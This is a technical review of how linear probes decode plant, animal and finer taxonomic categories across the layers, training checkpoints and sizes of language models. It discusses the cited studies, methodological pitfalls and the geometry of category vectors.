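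There is also evidence that much of the category information is available in the input embeddings (layer 0). *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments, in 34 everyday categories such as birds, fruit and furniture. It grouped the items by the similarity of their vectors in more than 40 models, without training a classifier, and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match, the input embeddings scored about 0.45 on average and the best hidden layer about 0.55, so the layers added only about a fifth of the best score. However, birds and furniture are easy to tell apart, so this is weak evidence about harder boundaries, such as the one between two families of birds.

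### Hypernyms and the centre of a flat curve

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) reports probe accuracy at every layer for "is a" relations. Diera and Scherp took 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of four relations, including hypernyms ("dog" and "animal") and the reverse, hyponyms ("dog" and "beagle"), plus 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together", averaged the activations over all tokens, and trained a multinomial probe at each layer to identify the relation. No word occurred in both the training and test sets.

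In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on hypernyms averaged 0.66 over the layers and peaked at 0.75, the largest gap found. For the other relations and the two smaller models, Pythia 70M and GPT-2, the peak was 0.02 to 0.07 above the average. Accuracy was therefore fairly flat across layers, and the position of the peak was too uncertain to assign any relation to a particular layer.

Diera and Scherp also conclude that most of the signal is in the middle layers, partly because its centre of mass is near the middle of the network. With $a_\ell$ as the accuracy at layer ℓ, they compute

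$$\text{centre of mass} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, a_\ell}{\sum_\ell a_\ell}$$

and divide by the number of the last layer. This is weak evidence, because a completely flat curve has its centre exactly in the middle. Suppose accuracy is 0.70 throughout the first half of a model and 0.80 throughout the second. The centre of mass is then at 52 per cent of the depth, though all of the improvement is in the second half. Subtracting the lowest accuracy from every layer first would move it to 75 per cent.

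### How the reading of a word changes the curve

The most detailed layer curves for the meaning of single words are in Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), *Where meaning lives*. They probed ten models for 58 properties of English words. Most are averages of human ratings or response times, such as how concrete a word is, how pleasant it is, or how early children learn it. Others, such as word frequency, come from text. They used linear probes to predict each property from the activations of 4,000 words, drawn at random from a list of 9,966. They tested the probes on words not used in training and repeated the procedure ten times.

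They obtained each word's activation in three ways, averaging over its tokens if it had several:

- *isolated*, with the word as the only input;
- *template*, with the word in the sentence "What is the meaning of the word [word]?";
- *averaged*, with the mean over 50 sentences from the web that contain the word.

Giving the word some context raised the median selectivity by 0.112 (on the scale of *R*²), and selectivity rose for all 58 properties. With isolated words, selectivity varied more unevenly across layers and peaked later. With either kind of context, it varied less and stayed at 80 to 90 per cent of its peak through much of the network. Researchers who probed only isolated words could therefore place a property in a late layer when probing whole sentences would find it in almost every layer.

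Isolated organism names are a poor default because many are ambiguous. Averaging over real sentences gave the best results, but a probe could use the words before the name, such as "planted" before "an oak". A fixed template avoids this problem, and Tikhomirova and Wulff found it almost as good with much less computation.

The final layer was never the most selective for any property in any model. In the five decoders, the type of model that includes GPT and Llama, the most selective layer was in the last fifth of the layers in only 0.86 per cent of cases. In the five encoders, such as BERT, the figure was 7.4 per cent, but it rises to 29.7 per cent when layers are ranked by plain *R*² instead of selectivity. The control probes, trained on shuffled values, had *R*² values as low as −0.58, so a layer can gain selectivity because its control probe fails badly. The late decline in decoders doesn't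 depend on the choice of measure, since their figure was also small with plain *R*² (0.52 per cent).

Properties also tended to peak in a similar order across models. Word frequency was most accessible early, and concreteness and pleasantness came later. If kingdom behaves like other aspects of meaning, its curve should peak after the frequency curve. Plotting both curves for the same organisms would be a simple check, because if the kingdom curve closely follows the frequency curve, it may come from a difference in frequency between plant and animal names.

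### Word identity fades while grammar stays

*Model Internal Sleuthing* plotted probe accuracy by layer for the lexeme of a word in running text (the base word that "walk" and "walked" share) and for its inflection (such as past tense or plural). In the 19 of its 25 models that it tested on English, linear probes identified the lexeme with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers. Accuracy then fell with depth, most steeply in encoders and least steeply in large decoders. For inflection, accuracy stayed between about 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer. In Turkish, where one base word can take very many forms, lexeme accuracy dropped from 0.95 to 0.25.

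Part of the contrast may arise because there are far more lexeme classes than inflection classes, and rare lexemes caused many of the errors. Lexeme selectivity was also close to zero at all depths, so the high early scores come mostly from recognising words.

Like the lexeme, kingdom is determined by the word, and like inflection, it has only a few classes that many words share. To see which it resembles more, one could train another probe at each layer to identify the organism, using several sentences per organism. If "oak" becomes harder to tell from "beech" in later layers while "plant" stays easy to decode, those layers retain the category but lose the particular name. If accuracy falls on both tasks together, the plant–animal probe may depend on the identity of the words.

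*How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports a third shape, for probes that identified which of five languages a text was in. Across six models, accuracy rose by an average of 76 percentage points between layer 0 and layer 1 and stayed above 90 per cent from there on. Multi-token organism names could easily produce a similar jump when attention carries information from their earlier tokens to the last one. Pooling them with single-token names would then give a steep early rise that has little to do with taxonomy, so the two groups need separate curves.

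### Reading at the end of a question

All these late declines were measured in activations at the word itself or averaged over a text. At the end of a question, accuracy can instead rise in the late layers, as Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) found in *Character Information in Language Models*. They trained probes for spelling, such as a word's last letter, on activations from 16 models, taken either at the word in a statement ("The word 'cat' appears in this sentence.") or at the last token of a question prompt ("The last letter of the word 'cat' is").

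The baseline was the best prediction possible from simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains. At the word, 73 per cent of the probe's advantage over this baseline was already present at layer 0 for the last letter, and 53 to 56 per cent for the first letter. At the end of the question, accuracy had a small peak about a tenth of the way through the model and rose again past the halfway point, most strongly in larger models. The probe predicted the word's length no better than the baseline at the word, but it did better than the baseline at the end of the question when the prompt included three solved examples.

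The analogous prompt for organisms would be "An oak is a kind of". A rise in probe accuracy in the late layers at "of" wouldn't show that the category was also available at "oak". Layer curves from different studies are comparable only if the studies probe the same token position.

### An expectation for kingdom, order and family

*Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026) compared coarse and fine distinctions in several sizes of Qwen3 and Gemma 3. It used human concreteness ratings to build one easy task, separating very abstract words from very concrete ones, and three harder tasks, separating words with similar ratings. Probes did well on the easy task even in shallow layers. Among the harder tasks, the one with words from the middle of the scale was the easiest and the one with abstract words was the hardest. Accuracy rose quickly in the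 early layers, peaked in the middle layers and then declined.

If taxonomy behaves like concreteness, a probe should separate plants from animals well at layer 0 or soon after, and its accuracy should then stay nearly flat. For orders within a class, such as bats and rodents, accuracy should start lower and gain more from the middle layers. For families within an order, such as cats and dogs, the gain should be larger still. Nobody seems to have tested this inference.

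A fair test would use two groups at every rank, with the same number of training organisms in each group, so that guessing always scores 50 per cent. Otherwise a family probe would score lower just because it has more classes and fewer examples of each. Few kinds of cat or dog are familiar, so the researcher would have to average over many pairs of families. The expectation is wrong if the family curves start as high as the kingdom curve or peak earlier.

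Some existing results support the ordering by difficulty, but not the ordering by layer. The tree of 26 animals in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* was more accurate for classes than for orders and families. The features that mattered for an animal's class generally also mattered for its order, and those that mattered for its order generally also mattered for its family. A finer category seems to need the general features plus additional ones.

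*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), however, found that models given a specific kind of thing in Italian were better at predicting its everyday category, such as "fir", than its broad category, such as "plant", even though there were 187 everyday categories to choose from and only 12 broad ones. One explanation it offers is that texts mention a specific kind together with its everyday category more often. If that also shapes activations, the order in which groups become decodable across layers would follow everyday vocabulary instead of taxonomic rank. Families that match common words, such as cats and bears, could be decodable as early as kingdoms, and orders without a common name, such as Fagales, would become decodable last.

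### Causal tracing in GPT-2

*Beyond Individual Facts*, an older study, looked for an ordering by rank in the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL using a different method, causal tracing. This method adds noise to the name at the start of a factual statement, which makes the model less likely to complete the statement correctly. It then restores the original output of one component and measures how much of the lost probability returns. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote about 52,000 statements for eight ranks above the crow and the dog, and the tracing used the 20 to 23 per cent that GPT-2 XL completed correctly.

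This is the layer whose MLP had the largest average effect at the last token of the name:

| Rank | Birds | Layer | Dogs | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | American crow | 5 | Domestic dog | 16 |
| Genus | *Corvus* | 4 | *Canis* | 5 |
| Family | Corvidae | 16 | Caniformia (a suborder) | 15 |
| Order | Passeriformes | 5 | Carnivora | 15 |
| Class | Aves | 15 | Mammalia | 15 |
| Phylum | Chordata, without birds | 15 | Chordata, without mammals | 5 |
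| Kingdom | Animalia | 5 | Animalia | 5 |
| Domain | Eukaryota | 11 | Eukaryota | 11 |

There is no progression from general to specific. Most of the maxima are near layer 5 or layer 15, which is consistent with an effect that has two peaks of similar height, where small differences determine which is higher. The effects are also small, with maxima between 0.05 and 0.14.

The study found that the layers ranked similarly in importance for birds and for dogs, with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation between either group and a set of miscellaneous facts was only 0.11, but with facts about car parts it was 0.62. The same GPT models wrote the statements about birds, dogs and car parts, so a shared style may explain part of the similarity.

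These results make it less plausible that each taxonomic rank has its own layer, but they don't contradict the expectation for probes. The statements were facts about crows or mammals, and few were necessarily about classification. Tracing also finds where an activation affects the answer, which may not be where a probe decodes a category best.

### Why the best layer looks too good

Many papers report only the accuracy at the best layer, and this number is biased upwards. Suppose that a probe's true accuracy is 0.90 at all 33 layers and the test set has 100 organisms. The measured accuracy at one layer then has a standard deviation of

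$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{100}} = 0.03 .$$

If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of the 33 scores would be about two standard deviations above the true value, or about 0.96 on average. Chance would determine which layer scored highest, and a different layer would probably do so on a new sample of organisms. With 1,000 test organisms, the expected highest score falls to about 0.92.

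In a real model, the results from different layers are far from independent, because every probe is tested on the same organisms and each layer's activation is the previous one plus an addition. A sponge misclassified as a plant at layer 14 will probably be misclassified at layer 15 too. If the results for every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.8, the excess would be multiplied by √(1 − 0.8), or about 0.45, which would reduce it to just under 0.03. That is still enough to create an apparent difference between two models. The bias is larger for models with more layers and for smaller test sets, so Nadaf's best-layer scores for hypernyms, which come from very few test words, are especially prone to it.

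Choosing the layer on data separate from the test data avoids inflating the reported accuracy. Acharya and colleagues split their words into three parts and chose the layer for each part by the accuracy on the other two. Choosing the best layer on the test words themselves instead raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. They probed only 12 layers and used 800 examples per task, so the difference should be larger in a study that probes every layer and uses 100 organisms.

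Their separation was incomplete, as they point out, because the probes used to choose the layer had been trained partly on the test words. A cleaner version divides the organisms into three fixed sets, and the researcher trains the probes on the first, picks the layer on the second, and measures accuracy once on the third. Each family should stay within one set. Otherwise, if there are oaks in both the second and third sets, the researcher will tend to pick a layer that happens to work well for the oaks in the third. The control task should use the layer chosen for the real task, because picking the best layer for each task would add a separate bias to each of the two accuracies being subtracted.

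## How accuracy changes with model size and training

A layer curve describes one model at one point, usually the end of training. Researchers can also train the same probe on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, or on models of different sizes. Work on much smaller networks predicts that a network learns the difference between plants and animals before it learns to separate birds from fish or trees from flowers.

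### Rumelhart's network

Around 1990, the psychologist David Rumelhart trained a small neural network on facts about eight organisms: pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon. The network has one input unit for each organism and one for each of four relations ("is a", "is", "can" and "has"). Given "canary" and "can", for example, it should output "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". Each organism's unit feeds a small hidden layer, whose activations play the same role as a language model's hidden activations for the organism's name.

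The network starts with small random weights, so all eight organisms begin with weak and similar hidden activations. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. In later simulations of a similar network, the activations for plants and animals separated first. Birds then separated from fish and trees from flowers, and the individual organisms separated last.

### Singular values and learning times

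Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explained this order with a simpler network whose learning they could describe exactly. If the vector *x* identifies an organism, the network computes

$$h = W^1 x, \qquad \hat y = W^2 h,$$

where *h* is the hidden activation and ŷ contains the predicted properties. The network is linear, so a single matrix could make the same predictions. The second matrix changes only how the network learns.

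The following table extends their example of four organisms. A 1 means that the organism has the property, and a 0 means that it doesn't.

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

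A singular value decomposition splits such a table into separate patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. The pattern for animals against plants is (1, 1, −1, −1). Multiplying each row by this pattern and summing gives 0, 2, −2, 1, 1, −1 and −1. The squares of these numbers sum to 12. Dividing by 4, the sum of the pattern's own squares, gives 3, so the singular value is √3, or 1.73. The pattern for canary against salmon, (1, −1, 0, 0), has a singular value of only 1 because just two properties distinguish these two organisms, while four organisms and six properties contribute to the plant–animal pattern.

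Saxe and colleagues showed that a pattern with singular value *s* takes the time

$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

to grow from a small starting strength ε to almost its full strength, where τ sets the unit of time. With one weight matrix instead of two, the time is τ ln(*s*/ε), without the division by *s*. The times below are for ε = 0.01, in units of τ.

| Pattern | Singular value | Time with two matrices | Time with one matrix |
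|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Canary against salmon | 1.00 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Oak against rose | 1.00 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

A network with two matrices takes about 1.5 times as long to learn to distinguish a canary from a salmon as to distinguish animals from plants. This is because each matrix changes in proportion to the other, so the network learns a pattern slowly while both are small and then faster, with learning speeding up sooner for stronger patterns. A network with one matrix lacks this feedback and learns everything at about the same time.

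The network also makes temporary mistakes. After it has learned only what all four organisms share, its prediction for "flies" is 0.25 for each of them. Once it has learned to separate animals from plants, the prediction is 0.5 for the canary and the salmon and 0 for the plants. It falls back to 0 for the salmon only when the network learns to separate the two animals. Saxe and colleagues compare this to young children who believe that worms have bones.

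Networks don't always learn the broadest distinction first. Saxe and colleagues show that an intermediate category such as "bird" can have a larger singular value than "animal", and so be learned earlier, if its members are very similar to each other and very different from neighbouring groups. A language model might likewise learn "tree" before "plant".

The theory predicts when a difference between hidden activations becomes large, but a linear probe only needs the difference to be consistent. With enough training examples, a probe could therefore detect a distinction well before the difference reaches its full size. This makes the order in which probes become accurate a better test of the theory than the exact point in the model's training at which each one does.

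### Coarse and fine categories in language models

No published study seems to have measured how the accuracy of a plant–animal probe changes as a language model trains. The closest experiment with real organism names is in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025), which trained a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that lives in water is", followed by the name of a suitable plant or animal. After 20 passes through the data, the model's predictions distinguished descriptions that fit any animal from those that fit any plant. It learned narrower groups, such as organisms that live in water or reproduce with pollen, between passes 40 and 200.

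The theory also extends to next-word prediction. Here a table records which words can follow which contexts, and the time to learn each pattern in the table is again proportional to 1 divided by the pattern's singular value. The result should carry over to large models if word co-occurrence in ordinary text has a similar coarse-to-fine structure. However, the proof replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with squared error and assumes that the vector for each context can be set freely, which is not true of a real transformer.

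Studies of other categories also found that models learn broad categories before narrow ones. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) trained a transformer for 150,000 steps on an artificial grammar with categories at three levels. The broadest categories had appeared in the token vectors by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000. For real language, *Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) found that GPT-2 small learned how a class of words behaves before it learned how particular words in that class do.

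In models trained on ordinary text, broad categories appear very early in training. The WordNet categories that He and colleagues recovered from Pythia's unembedding vectors became decodable between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through. Hidden activations could follow a different schedule, but with ten checkpoints spaced evenly over training, the accuracy of a plant–animal probe would probably have levelled off by the first.

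### Structure that appears and then fades

More training does not always make categories clearer. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained transformers on three artificial languages. In the simplest, each input combines a colour, a shape and an identifying number, and the model has to produce one of eight labels. For example, the label for "768 dark-red small-circle" is "red circle". Nothing in the labels indicates that a red circle and a red square have something in common.

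By about the 30th pass through the data, inputs with the same colour or shape had similar activations in the last layer. By pass 10,000, this similarity had weakened, and the activations were approaching an arrangement in which all eight labels are equally far apart. Larger models reached a higher peak of similarity and came closer to this equal spacing. The other two languages showed the same early peak, but some of the category structure remained at the end of training.

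A linear probe trained on all eight labels could miss this change, because eight equally spaced points are in general position and the probe can still separate red from blue perfectly. But if the researcher leaves the red star out of training, the probe has no basis for classifying it, because the star's activation is no closer to the other red shapes than to the blue ones. Similarly, if a model represented "oak" as no more similar to "beech" than to "fox", only a test on organisms left out of the probe's training would detect the loss.

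This probably does not happen in large language models. Zhao and colleagues point out that their models saw the same examples many times, whereas language models usually see most of their text only once. The category structure could also remain visible in the earlier and middle layers, where researchers usually probe.

### An invented taxonomy added to a model's training

Researchers who use real organisms can't control how often a model has read that an oak is a tree. *Latent Taxonomies* avoids this problem with invented words. Its taxonomy is a tree that splits in two three times, ending in eight entities. Each entity gets two properties from each level of the tree, so entities in the same pair share six properties, those in the same half but different pairs share four, and those in different halves share two. The text consists of sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly", which link one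 entity to one property, and it never names the categories.

The researchers resumed training Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion. For 5,000 steps, four of the 32 text sequences in each batch were about the invented taxonomy and the rest came from the model's original training data. They then trained the models for another 5,000 steps without the text about the taxonomy.

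The test for whether the activations formed the right tree paired the most similar entities, then paired the pairs, and so on. This always produces a tree of the right shape, but there are 315 ways to place eight entities in it, so OLMo 2 1B's perfect match is unlikely to be luck. During training, Pythia 160M went from not matching the right tree to matching it almost perfectly. The published trees come from a single run for each model, but in three runs of Pythia 160M, each with new words, entities that shared a deeper category were also more similar on average.

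#### Induction, prior training and size

The main measurements concern induction, which here means extending a new fact from one entity to similar ones. Someone who learns that robins have a certain bone will expect sparrows to have it sooner than whales. In the experiment, the model reads that one entity has a new property *P*, but never reads this about the other entity in the pair, the target. Six control properties $C_i$ each belong to one entity outside the pair. The measure is

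$$\text{induction advantage} = \log p(P \mid \text{target}) - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} \log p(C_i \mid \text{target}),$$

averaged over 12 sentence templates. A positive value means that the model favours the property of the target's closest relative. The advantage was positive when the taxonomy was in the training text, and it vanished when the researchers removed the shared properties, which were the only evidence for the categories.

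The researchers trained checkpoints of Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, taken from the start to the end of their original training, on the same taxonomy. Later checkpoints generally showed stronger induction. However, when models of different sizes were trained on the same invented text, the larger ones showed weaker induction. In the Pythia family, larger models also memorised the individual facts faster. The researchers suggest that a small model can't store every fact separately fast enough and has to rely on shared categories, while a large one can simply memorise the facts.

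A probe for plants and animals wouldn't necessarily do worse on larger models. Induction is a property of the model's predictions, and a model could keep the groups perfectly separable in its activations without extending a new fact from one member to another. The published trees cover only one size in each family, so we can't tell from them whether the tree gets weaker with size. Eight entities are also too few to train a probe and test it on new ones.

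The size result may also depend on the amount of training text. Developers normally train larger models on more data, and *Latent Taxonomies* notes that larger models might need more exposure before they form categories. Real taxonomic facts are also rarer and more irregular than the invented sentences, which appeared in every batch. When the invented text stopped, both the invented facts and the induction faded within a few hundred steps, but text about real plants and animals appears throughout training.

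### Animals and vegetables in three sizes of Pythia

In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) compared real organism words across model size and training, using a method they later called ExpertLens. They looked for "expert" neurons, single units whose activation separates sentences about a concept, such as "dog", from other sentences. For each concept, they used 400 sentences about it and 1,000 about other things.

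One test took the neurons that were experts for all four of cat, dog, cheetah and horse, and measured what share were also experts for "animal". It did the same for carrot, potato, pumpkin and corn with "vegetable", and for eight domains unrelated to organisms. Pythia's training has 143,000 steps.

| Model | Animal, step 4,000 | Animal, end | Vegetable, step 4,000 | Vegetable, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
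| Pythia 70M | 0% | 100% | 67% | 68% |
| Pythia 1B | 84% | 61% | 77% | 78% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 42% | 80% | 69% |

At step 512, the share was 0 for both domains in the two larger models. Fedzechkina and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy is stable from about step 4,000, under 3 per cent of the way through training, and differs little between model sizes. The results for vegetables fit this conclusion better than those for animals, whose share fell in both larger models after step 4,000.

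At the end of training, the share for animals was also lower in larger models, at 100 per cent in Pythia 70M and 42 per cent in Pythia 12B. This is weak evidence that larger models represent the category less well, because small models have fewer expert neurons and the 100 per cent may come from only a few of them. The 42 per cent is still far above the 1 per cent the researchers got when they assigned four random words to "animal", and the 8 per cent they got when they assigned it the members of another domain.

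They also measured how well the overlap between two concepts' expert neurons matched human similarity ratings. The correlation was 0.70 for the smallest model, 0.77 for the middle one and 0.79 for the largest, while people agreed with one another at 0.84. They warn that their task may be too easy to distinguish the models.

The experiment's four animals are all mammals, and "vegetable" is a culinary category, so the results provide little evidence about the boundary between kingdoms. The method also examines neurons one at a time, so it could miss information that a linear probe could read from several neurons together.

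### Why model sizes are hard to compare

Larger models have wider activations, so a probe trained on them has more parameters. The activations of Pythia 70M contain 512 numbers and those of Pythia 12B contain 5,120, so a logistic probe has 513 parameters for the first and 5,121 for the second. By Cover's theorem, the probe can fit half of all random labellings of about 1,000 organisms in the small model and of about 10,000 in the large one. With a list of 2,000 organisms, it could memorise almost any labels in Pythia 12B and almost none in Pythia 70M. The extra parameters can raise test accuracy by letting the probe combine more information, or lower it by letting the probe fit chance patterns in the training list. Either effect could be mistaken for a difference between the models themselves.

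Easy distinctions also leave little room for improvement. Suppose a plant–animal probe gets 196 of 200 test organisms right in a small model and 198 in a large one. If the two models differ on only two organisms, and the large one is right on both, this result would occur by chance one time in four even if the models were equally good.

The same problem affects studies of other concepts. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, trained multinomial probes to assign statements from a personality questionnaire to one of five traits, such as extraversion. In each of three model families, a model with 2 to 3 billion parameters and one with 7 to 8 billion gave nearly the same accuracy at every depth. But the questionnaire has only 60 statements. If the true accuracy is 90 per cent, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the study could easily miss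 a real difference of 5 points.

Harada and Hamada contrast their result with earlier work in which probes for geographic coordinates improved with model size. They suggest that small models can learn personality traits from common vocabulary, while coordinates depend on facts about particular places. Taxonomy probably includes both kinds of knowledge. Training text contains enough about oaks and foxes for a small model to separate them, but the family of an obscure beetle is a specific fact, more like the coordinates of a place.

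Models of different sizes often differ in other ways too. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) probed models for whether an answer was correct, and the area under the curve rose from 0.80 in GPT-2 to 0.84 in GPT-2 Large. It also rose from 0.94 in Qwen2 7B to 0.95 in Qwen2.5 14B, but Qwen2.5 is a newer generation. The four models in which Sakata and colleagues tested organisms also come from two families and several versions. Pythia is better suited to measuring the effect of size, because its models were all trained on the same text in the same order.

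### Ways to make the comparison fairer

#### Using the same number of dimensions

The most direct way to correct for differences in model width is to reduce every model's activations to the same number of dimensions before training the probe. Researchers usually do this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Keeping the first 64 directions gives the probe 65 parameters in every model.

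Reducing the number of dimensions in the activations often lowers a probe's accuracy only slightly. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), reducing activations to 64 dimensions changed the AUROC of a probe based on class means by less than one percentage point. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) varied the number of dimensions for Pythia 70M and 410M on nine language tasks. The best number depended on the amount of training data and the label noise, but did not vary systematically with model size. With large datasets, accuracy kept rising with more dimensions.

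But PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, which may not be the ones that distinguish the classes. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) used probes to identify which of ten languages a word belonged to. In the middle layers of several model families, a probe on the directions that held 98 per cent of the variance scored about 9 per cent, no better than guessing, while a probe on the discarded directions scored at least 99 per cent.

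This failure can depend on model size. In the BLOOM family it occurred in models with 1.1 billion parameters or more, while in the 560-million-parameter model accuracy on the retained directions never fell below 77 per cent. A researcher who relied on PCA alone would have concluded that the larger models had lost the information. If the same happened with organisms, larger models would seem to encode less taxonomic information. It is therefore important to also report accuracy on the full activations and to try several numbers of PCA dimensions.

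#### Finer groups and rarer species

Models can differ more on harder distinctions. In Bio-VQA, the benchmark of organism photographs, Rayeed and colleagues found that average accuracy fell from 54.5 per cent at class to 38.2 at family, 24.7 at genus and 12.3 for the scientific name. The best model scored 73.1 per cent at class and 61.2 at family, so its lead over the average grew from 19 to 23 points. For the scientific name it scored 26.9 per cent, and its lead shrank to 15 points because every model did badly. Probes could show the same pattern, with the clearest differences between models at ranks of moderate difficulty.

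Testing species that are rarely mentioned in text is another way to avoid the ceiling. A researcher can sort organisms into bands by how often their names occur in text, with foxes in one band and fossas (cat-like predators from Madagascar) in another, and measure accuracy separately in each. If model size matters mainly for rare facts, large and small models should have similar accuracy in the common bands and very different accuracy in the rare ones.

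Some groups may be too small or too poorly documented for a model to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues calculated such a limit for their linear network. Suppose a group of $K_o$ objects tends to share $K_f$ features, in a world of $N_o$ objects and $N_f$ features. If a feature of the group occurs in its members with probability *p*, and features otherwise occur with probability *q*, the group's coherence is

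$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}},$$

and the network learns nothing about the group unless *C* is above 1. With 1,000 objects, 1,600 features and a first factor of 1, a group of 40 objects with 40 shared features has a coherence of 1.26, enough to learn. A group of 30 objects with 30 shared features has a coherence of 0.71. The exact limit won't apply to a transformer, but it illustrates how a slightly smaller group could go from learnable to invisible.

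#### Varying the number of training organisms

Probes trained on two models can reach the same final accuracy but need different numbers of examples to get there. Here is an invented result for a plant–animal probe tested on held-out families.

| Training organisms | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 86% |
| 40 | 83% | 95% |
| 160 | 94% | 97% |
| 640 | 98% | 98% |

With 640 training organisms, the probe's accuracy looks identical on the small and large models. With 10, the probe does much better on the large model, which suggests that the large model represents the difference between plants and animals more consistently, so a few examples are enough to find the direction that separates them. To rule out width as the cause, the researcher would repeat the comparison with the same number of dimensions for each model. Results from 10 organisms also depend heavily on which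 10 the researcher picks, so each point on the curve of accuracy against number of training organisms should be an average over many random draws, with the same draws for both models.

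## How plants, animals and their subgroups are arranged in activation space

A plant–animal probe can score perfectly if a flat boundary separates the two kingdoms, even if the groups within each kingdom are placed at random. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the model arranges organisms as a taxonomy. To find out whether the groups are nested, researchers have to examine the distances and angles between them.

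### Two arrangements with the same probe accuracy

Suppose that activations have three numbers and that the members of each group lie close to one point.

| Group | Unrelated arrangement | Nested arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Fish | (1, −1, −1) | (2, −1, 0) |
| Flowers | (−1, 1, −1) | (−2, 0, 1) |
| Trees | (−1, −1, 1) | (−2, 0, −1) |

In both arrangements, the first number is positive for animals and negative for plants, so a logistic probe separates them with 100 per cent accuracy. In the unrelated arrangement, the second number separates birds and flowers from fish and trees just as well. Every group is 2.83 units from every other, so "animal" is no more natural a class than "bird or flower". In the nested arrangement, birds are 2 units from fish and 4.24 from flowers. A probe can still separate birds and flowers from fish and trees, but the gap between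 those classes is 1.41 units wide, compared with 4 between animals and plants.

Groups placed at random in a space with thousands of dimensions would resemble the unrelated arrangement, because random points in such a space are all about equally far apart. Probes would also separate these groups easily.

A researcher can tell the nested arrangement from the unrelated one by leaving a branch out of training. If the researcher trains the probe without fish and puts the boundary halfway between the birds and the middle of the plants, the probe classifies fish as animals in the nested arrangement and as plants in the unrelated one.

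In the nested arrangement, the line from plants to animals is at right angles to the line from fish to birds, because moving along the first line changes only the first number and moving along the other changes only the second. Moving a point from the plant side to the animal side therefore doesn't make it more like a bird than a fish.

### A vector for each category

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) predicted these right angles from the way a language model chooses its next word. They looked for a vector $c_{\text{animal}}$ that represents "is an animal". Adding it to the model's final activation should make animal words more likely, but it shouldn't change the odds of "dog" against "cat", or of mammals against birds. If it did, the vector would also represent something narrower than "animal".

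The addition raises each token's score by the product of $c_{\text{animal}}$ and the token's unembedding vector. The odds of "dog" against "cat" therefore stay the same only if both words have the same product with $c_{\text{animal}}$. This must hold for every pair of animal words, and also for every pair of other words. With a suitable choice of origin and length, the requirement becomes

$$c_{\text{animal}} \cdot g_v = \begin{cases} \lVert c_{\text{animal}} \rVert^2 & \text{if } v \text{ is an animal word,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

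where $g_v$ is a rescaled version of the unembedding vector of token *v*. Park and colleagues don't expect a trained model to meet this condition exactly. They expect the products for animal words to cluster around one value and those for other words around zero.

Since all animal words have the same product with $c_{\text{animal}}$, the difference between birds and other animals can't have any component along it. Park and colleagues prove that, if such vectors exist,

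$$c_{\text{animal}} \cdot (c_{\text{bird}} - c_{\text{animal}}) = 0, \qquad (c_{\text{animal}} - c_{\text{plant}}) \cdot (c_{\text{bird}} - c_{\text{mammal}}) = 0 .$$

The vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus another vector at right angles to it. A set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, forms a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one corner for each alternative. Four alternatives form a tetrahedron if the model can change the probability of each one freely.

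This rescaling, called whitening, subtracts the average unembedding vector and then stretches and rotates the space so that, across the whole vocabulary, the coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. The model's probabilities stay the same if the final activations undergo the matching inverse transformation, so Park and colleagues argue that the original angles between unembedding vectors have no special significance.

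#### The tests on WordNet

They took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 2B, counting plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They estimated each concept's vector from 70 per cent of its words, using a method related to the Fisher discriminant. They then took the dot product of this vector with the unembedding vectors of the held-out words and of words outside the category, and divided by the concept vector's squared length. The result should be 1 for members and 0 for other words, and the averages were close to these values for most concepts. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out members scored near 0.

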